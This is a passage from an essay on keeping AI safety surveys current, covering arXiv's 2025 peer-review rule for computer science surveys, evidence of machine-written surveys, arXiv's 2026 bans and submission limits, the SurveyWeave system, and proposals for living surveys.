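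Scaling this up to a whole field is not feasible. "Foundational Challenges" contains 214 research questions. If each one needed the 60 volunteer hours a month that Heron and colleagues recruited, the total would be nearly 13,000 hours a month, or about 80 people working full time, before counting the core teams. The real figure would be lower, because the pandemic produced an unusually large number of papers. But no amount of labour would help with questions such as what justifies choosing one set of values over another, because there are no studies to search for and no results that could trigger an update.

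Bereska and Gavves's review of interpretability is a harder test for living reviews, because its view of the field went out of date before the rest of its content. A monthly search might have found the experiments in which autoencoders lost to simpler tools, and a trigger rule could then have prompted a revision to a figure or a paragraph. Neither would have led the authors to stop defining the field by complete reverse engineering, because that decision required judging many results together.

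The physicists' list avoids the difficulty by leaving out interpretation. AI safety already has something close to it in the Shallow Review's links and the Repository's entries, but neither has a way for any researcher to propose an entry at any time and have it appear within days. People would probably use one, since commenters on the Shallow Review already send in corrections.

But the boundary of such a list is easier to draw in physics, where it is usually clear whether a paper applies machine learning to particle physics. Whether a paper on reducing a chatbot's factual errors belongs to alignment depends on which of the three meanings in Jha and colleagues a maintainer accepts, and contributors would often argue about this in pull requests. Software would not settle the argument, because someone has to write the reference text it compares papers with. A text about takeover by advanced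 systems would lead the filter to drop much of the work on bias, while one about reliable products would lead it to drop much of the theory. The maintainers could at least publish the text, so that readers would know which view of the field the selection was based on.

Survey writers in AI safety could add a status notice to ordinary surveys with little effort. A line on the first page could give the date of the last search and whether they still plan to revise. They could also revisit their own recommendations and note which ones the field has since dealt with, as one of Fok and colleagues' interviewees proposed. When Bereska and Gavves revised their review, rereading its claim about deception would have taken less time than finding new papers and would have helped a newcomer more.

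## Machine-written surveys and arXiv's 2025 rule

The computing researchers Fok and colleagues interviewed didn't update their published surveys, because updating one takes months and earns no credit. Software can now write a survey in a couple of hours for less than 30 dollars. So far this has led to many more surveys, and in October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science surveys that had not passed peer review. If the rule had existed earlier, the open-problems review of interpretability would have reached arXiv up to eight months later. The same software could help keep surveys current, but updating a survey is harder than writing a new one.

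### Evidence of a flood

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers send a website so many requests that it can't serve its real visitors. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, argue that machine-written surveys similarly overwhelm researchers, who have limited time to read. Their position paper appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

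The team collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 whose titles contained words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy". The number posted each year rose throughout and began to rise faster around 2022 and 2023, close to ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The team also ran the papers through a detector, which estimates how likely it is that software wrote a text, and the average score rose after 2022. The number of people who posted more than three surveys in one month with fewer than two collaborators also rose after 2022.

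Some papers contained phrases such as "as an AI language model", which their authors had forgotten to delete. Surveys on similar topics shared less than 40 per cent of their references before 2022 and more than 60 per cent afterwards, while two surveys picked at random shared under 1 per cent. Abstracts on similar topics also became more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.60 in 2022 to 0.84 in 2023, then falling slightly to 0.80 in 2024. Lin and colleagues noticed more than five reviews of one new software standard, the Model Context Protocol, in about a month.

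The rise is believable, but its size is uncertain. Two further detectors that the team used as a check also show scores rising by 23 and 16 per cent between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so they must be picking up something besides chatbots. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found a likely reason: some detectors apparently misclassify ordinary review prose as machine-written. They tried two detection methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, and one wrongly attributed 13.1 per cent of reviews to language models, but only 1.9 per cent of other papers.

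The overlap in references also has innocent explanations. The team compared only a handful of surveys per year, and surveys of the same fashionable topic will cite the same famous papers. Chu and Evans found that citations concentrate on a few papers as a field grows, with or without language models. The title search also misses open-problems papers such as "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" and "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models", whose titles contain none of the four listed words.

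Lin and colleagues worry most about newcomers, who can't easily tell a careful survey from an automatic one. Newcomers may also see many surveys on a topic and conclude that it is finished, even though most of the surveys repeat each other and name no open questions. If the surveys cite one another, weak work may come to look important.

### The rule of October 2025

On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that review articles and position papers in computer science must now pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before submission to arXiv. Authors must include proof, and The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

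arXiv relies on volunteer moderators, and its stated reason was the number of papers. According to a passage quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new results, and computer science had seen a particularly large increase.

arXiv also said that it was enforcing old rules more strictly, as 404 Media reported, because moderators had only ever accepted reviews at their own discretion. Elazar and Antoniak call it a change in all but name, which seems fairer. Whatever the written policy said, moderators had let "Foundational Challenges" and the open-problems review onto arXiv months before a journal published either.

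arXiv published no figures with the announcement, so Elazar and Antoniak produced some. They had a language model sort papers into reviews (including position papers) and everything else by title and abstract. They then ran a sample of 100 papers a month through Pangram, a commercial detector that had raised no false alarms on the older papers.

| Computer science papers on arXiv | Reviews | Other papers |
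|---|---|---|
| Share flagged as machine-written, 2023 | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Share flagged as machine-written, 2025 | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Estimated number flagged, 2025 | 4,783 | 26,801 |

Reviews are therefore more likely to be machine-written, as arXiv implied, but there are far fewer of them. The counts in the last row don't quite follow from the paper's 2025 totals of about 12,000 reviews and 141,000 other papers, but either way there are about six other machine-written papers for every machine-written review. Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

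That conclusion goes further than the data allow. They could study only papers that arXiv had posted, because their requests for data on submissions were unsuccessful. Their counts therefore leave out surveys that moderators spent time reading and then rejected. Detectors also can't distinguish a paper written by software from one that a non-native English speaker used software to polish. When the pair checked full texts instead of abstracts, the flagged shares fell by about half, though reviews still had the higher share. They also suggest a different reading of the rule, that arXiv is restricting the kind of paper that is easiest to write with software, whoever wrote it.

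### Who loses by it

The rule affects some subjects much more than others. Elazar and Antoniak classed 49.2 per cent of papers in arXiv's Computers & Society section as reviews, against 5.7 per cent in Machine Learning and 2.4 per cent in Computer Vision. Of the topics with at least 100 papers, "safety research" had the highest share, 59.7 per cent, but that label comes from the index OpenAlex and probably covers much more than AI safety. These shares are better read as an upper limit on what arXiv could lose, because the rule still admits a review once a journal or conference has accepted it, though Elazar and Antoniak describe them as papers that arXiv would censor.

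The delay probably hurts early-career authors most. Most of the survey authors Fok and colleagues interviewed were doctoral students. Before the rule, a student who finished a survey in the spring and applied for jobs in the autumn could list a preprint that employers could read and other researchers could cite. Under the rule, the student may have nothing on arXiv by then. A senior researcher with an invitation from a journal loses much less.

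Surveys also have too few outlets. Lin and colleagues note that many leading journals accept surveys but conferences usually don't, and they propose a dedicated, peer-reviewed outlet. AI safety researchers have somewhat more options, since *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* publishes surveys and the new Alignment Journal welcomes those that offer real synthesis.

A broader objection is that arXiv exists to share work before anyone has judged it. Avasthi (2026), in a blog post she drafted with the chatbot Claude, writes that supporters of open science keep accidentally building journals by adding filters whenever AI makes them nervous.

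The rule still helps newcomers who can't yet judge a survey's content. A computer science survey that first appears on arXiv after October 2025 should already have convinced at least one set of reviewers.

### Tighter limits in 2026

arXiv has since added two restrictions that apply to every kind of paper. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on its moderation team, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers show that they didn't check a language model's output. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence", according to arXiv's scientific director in CERN Courier (2026). Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover comments from the model. Maruccia reports that moderators must verify the evidence, that authors can appeal, and that anyone returning from a ban must first get work accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue.

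The ban covers every listed author. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* calls this harsh for large teams, whose members each write one part and trust the others. The largest AI safety surveys come from such teams. One invented reference in a paper like "Foundational Challenges" could bar 42 people from arXiv for a year. The false titles in the 2025 Shallow Review show that the risk is real. But a coordinator who knows about the ban has a good reason to check every reference.

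In October 2026 arXiv began to limit each submitter to two submissions a month and three active submissions, according to Avasthi. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so submitting a survey without proof of acceptance may use up half a month's allowance. She reports that in September arXiv received 40,363 submissions, twice as many as two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support requests. Gault (2026) also reports that submissions doubled and that moderators can't keep up. The 2025 rule on surveys didn't stop the growth, which is unsurprising if most of it came from other kinds of paper. In November, Jones (2026) reported in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that the limit had sharpened the debate about how to protect the scientific literature.

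### A safety survey under the rule

The dates of earlier surveys give a rough idea of how long the rule could delay readers' access. If it had applied when those surveys were finished, each would have reached arXiv only after acceptance.

| Survey | First posted on arXiv | Journal publication | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | January 2025 | September 2025 | Up to 8 months |
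| Anwar and colleagues | April 2024 | September 2024 | Up to 5 months |
| Ji and colleagues | October 2023 | About two years later | Up to 2 years |

These figures are upper limits, because journals accept papers some time before publishing them, and authors who knew about the rule might have submitted sooner. An eight-month delay would still matter a great deal for the interpretability review, because Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025. Newcomers had 11 months to read the review before that announcement, but under the rule they might have had three.

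arXiv's rule doesn't stop authors from posting a survey on their own website or on a forum. People at well-known companies are best placed to do this because their companies' websites already have readers. Everyone else would be publishing on sites that ordinary indexes often don't cover.

The rule covers submission, so it is unclear whether moderators would require new proof of peer review for a heavily expanded version of a survey already on arXiv. If they don't, authors can revise older surveys as freely as before, and an accepted survey could later gain large sections that no reviewer has seen. If they do, every major update would have to go through a journal again, and few authors would bother. Either way, the rule keeps early drafts of new surveys off arXiv. Had it applied earlier, readers would have had to find the first four versions of Ji and colleagues' survey elsewhere.

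Whether the rule affects an open-problems paper depends on how arXiv sorts submissions. A contact inside arXiv told Elazar and Antoniak that a first filter uses only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator then decides on the papers it flags. An open-problems paper may get past the filter if its title lacks the usual words. But it mainly lists questions, so it has few new results to point to, and a moderator could also class its advice on what to work on as a position. Elazar and Antoniak agreed closely when they sorted 200 papers themselves, which suggests that most cases are easy, but they warn that papers mixing argument, literature and experiments are hard to place. "Foundational Challenges" would be a borderline case, since its authors say they don't try to survey any area comprehensively, so it would have been safer to have it accepted by a journal or conference first.

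### How software writes a survey

Early systems worked in one pass. They searched for papers, made an outline, and wrote each section from the papers found for it, so a mistake in the search stayed in the finished survey. Later systems revisit some of their decisions. SurveyGen-I, from 2025, can change its outline while writing, but only for parts it has not yet written.

*SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage system from November 2026 that uses three agents, each running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. One agent manages the papers, one the outline and one the text. Each can ask the others for changes, so the system can return to all three.

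**Collecting papers.** The system searches a database of 294,000 AI papers, mostly from four sections of arXiv. A language model labels about 500 of them as relevant or not, and those labels train a program that needs much less computation to rank the rest. The language model then reads down the ranking in batches of 100 and stops when two batches in a row contain fewer than 4 per cent relevant papers. On average it judged 5,392 papers and kept 1,187. The system then adds background papers that the relevant ones often cite, up to a limit of 16√*N*, where *N* is the number of relevant papers. The limit is 320 for 400 relevant papers and 640 for 1,600. It grows slowly because Zhang and colleagues think that a fairly small body of influential work provides enough context.

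To outline a survey, the software gives each paper short topic tags and groups the papers into at most 200 clusters. It also prepares two reports on the field's main ideas and disputed boundaries, one from the web and one from earlier surveys. It then drafts three outlines that divide the field differently, for example by method or by generation of techniques. It chooses one and adds useful parts of the others.

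For each section, the software ranks candidate papers, using citations for older papers and a language model's quality score for recent ones, and picks three to ten. If a section has too little evidence, the outline agent cuts it, narrows it, merges it with another or keeps it short.

The system first writes a short trial draft to find where sections overlap. It then writes the sections in order, makes figures and tables, and adds the introduction and abstract last. The agents review the result for up to three rounds.

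The finished surveys averaged about 18,000 words and 157 cited papers. They cost 27.82 dollars each at list prices and took 113 minutes.

When the team stopped the agents from reviewing any of each other's decisions, the average score fell from 88.5 to 84.0 out of 100.

### How good the results are

Zhang and colleagues compared the systems on 36 topics with their own test, which measures evidence, coverage, synthesis, new insight and presentation. They also used an older test from another team.

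| System | Own test, overall (0–100) | Own test, new insight (0–100) | Older test (1–5) | Cost per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyWeave | 87.5 | 78.0 | 4.58 | $27.82 |
| SurveyForge | 81.3 | 84.5 | 4.05 | $7.60 |
| TargetedRAG | 81.1 | 74.3 | 4.51 | $0.40 |
| Codex, a general-purpose agent | 79.9 | 76.4 | 4.51 | $1.05 |

SurveyWeave leads SurveyForge by 6.2 points, but the gap is 3.2 without figures and tables, which SurveyForge doesn't produce.

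The most revealing comparison is with TargetedRAG, which sends a language model a single request containing the titles and abstracts of 300 papers that SurveyWeave had already collected. It takes about 12 minutes. On the older test it beat SurveyWeave on 14 topics, lost on 15 and tied on seven. Anyone with a decent list of papers can therefore spend 40 cents and get a respectable-looking survey, which explains much of arXiv's problem.

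Language models did nearly all the marking, including the one that wrote the surveys. The only human raters were three of the paper's co-authors, who knew that SurveyWeave had written everything they read. They rated 25 of their 45 assigned surveys, giving an average of 4.28 out of 5. On their scale, a 4 means accurate and well organised but mostly summary, "without much insight".

The scores for evidence are high, but about one in 40 of the factual claims that the judges could assess lacked full support in the cited papers. The scores for insight are puzzling. That measure mainly rewards going beyond earlier surveys, yet SurveyForge, which builds its outlines from human-written surveys, did best on it. Either borrowing from surveys on other subjects produces new ways to divide a field, or the measure doesn't capture what a specialist would call insight.

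None of the 36 topics is alignment or interpretability. The closest is the security of AI agents against hidden instructions. AI safety would be harder for the system in several ways:

- The database starts in 2023. The software can recover up to 250 older papers that its sources cite often, but the early interpretability work that popular guides leave out may not be among them.
- It consists mostly of arXiv papers, so it would miss many of the forum posts and company reports that the field relies on.
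- Ranking older papers by citations favours work that is already famous.
- Earlier surveys help to shape the outline. A survey of interpretability generated in 2026 could easily inherit a goal that one of the leading teams had just given up.

The last problem could grow if the earlier surveys were also machine-written, since a poor set of categories could then pass from one to the next. arXiv's rule offers some protection by keeping unreviewed surveys out of the collection that such software searches.

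Missed papers are also hard to detect. After it stops reading, SurveyWeave checks up to 100 random papers from those it hasn't judged. If one in a thousand of the remaining papers were relevant, nearly 290 in all, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about nine times in ten.

### Software as a maintainer

A machine can write a survey for under 30 dollars, so anyone could generate a new one every month for about 330 dollars a year. By contrast, the pandemic review by Heron and colleagues needed 20 volunteers just to screen its search results. Some of the infrastructure for monthly surveys exists. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) describes a system that has a database of about two million arXiv papers and processes new ones as they appear, so its next survey can include them.

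But a newly generated survey might divide the field differently, drop papers that readers relied on, or change a judgement for reasons unrelated to new research. Zhang and colleagues generated only one survey per topic with each system, so their results don't show how much two runs on the same papers would differ. Until someone measures that, readers can't tell whether a change between the June and July versions reflects July's research. Medicine's reporting checklist for living reviews is meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

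An updating system would have to find the sections that new papers affect, leave sound sections alone, and record what it changed. Zhang and colleagues call this a natural extension of their design, since each agent already handles one part of the survey, but they leave it for future work. A new paper that undermines a category or a judgement is much harder to handle than one that only changes a figure, because software that compares new papers with existing sections will tend to fit them into the current headings.

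The Shallow Review would be good material for testing software that writes surveys, because its team has published the 3,300 candidate links for 2025 along with the finished review. Researchers could give the software the 2024 edition and those links, ask for an update, and compare the result with the edition that people wrote. They could check in particular whether the software gave emergent misalignment the separate heading it needed. They would have to use a model whose training data ended before the 2025 edition appeared, because a later model might reproduce that edition from its training data.

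Lin and colleagues propose a more ambitious arrangement called Dynamic Live Surveys. Someone sets up a wiki on a topic and states its scope, main questions and key papers. Software monitors preprint servers, conference proceedings and benchmark rankings, and adds summaries of new results within hours. Specialists correct the summaries, revise the categories and settle conflicting interpretations. The site records every change and who made it. People who disagree about the categories can develop a separate version, and contributors vote on whether to merge it. Once or twice every six months the site saves a fixed, citable copy, and contributors get badges or co-authorship of that copy.

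The division of labour is sensible, and it matches what Fok and colleagues' interviewees said they would accept. But Lin and colleagues call it an experimental idea and report no trial of it. The proposal depends on specialists contributing every month, and the pandemic reviews lost their specialists once normal duties returned. Badges are a weak substitute for the credit that universities give to a first publication. Someone would also have to check the frequent automatic additions. If software added 500 claims a month and made errors at SurveyWeave's rate, about 12 of them would lack full support.

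Voting suits some questions better than others. Contributors could probably agree on which detector scored highest on a given test, but a vote on what counts as alignment would depend on who had joined the site.

arXiv's rule creates one more difficulty that the proposal does not deal with. Each fixed copy would be a new review article. To post it on arXiv as a new paper, the contributors would first need a journal or conference to accept it, two to four times a year.
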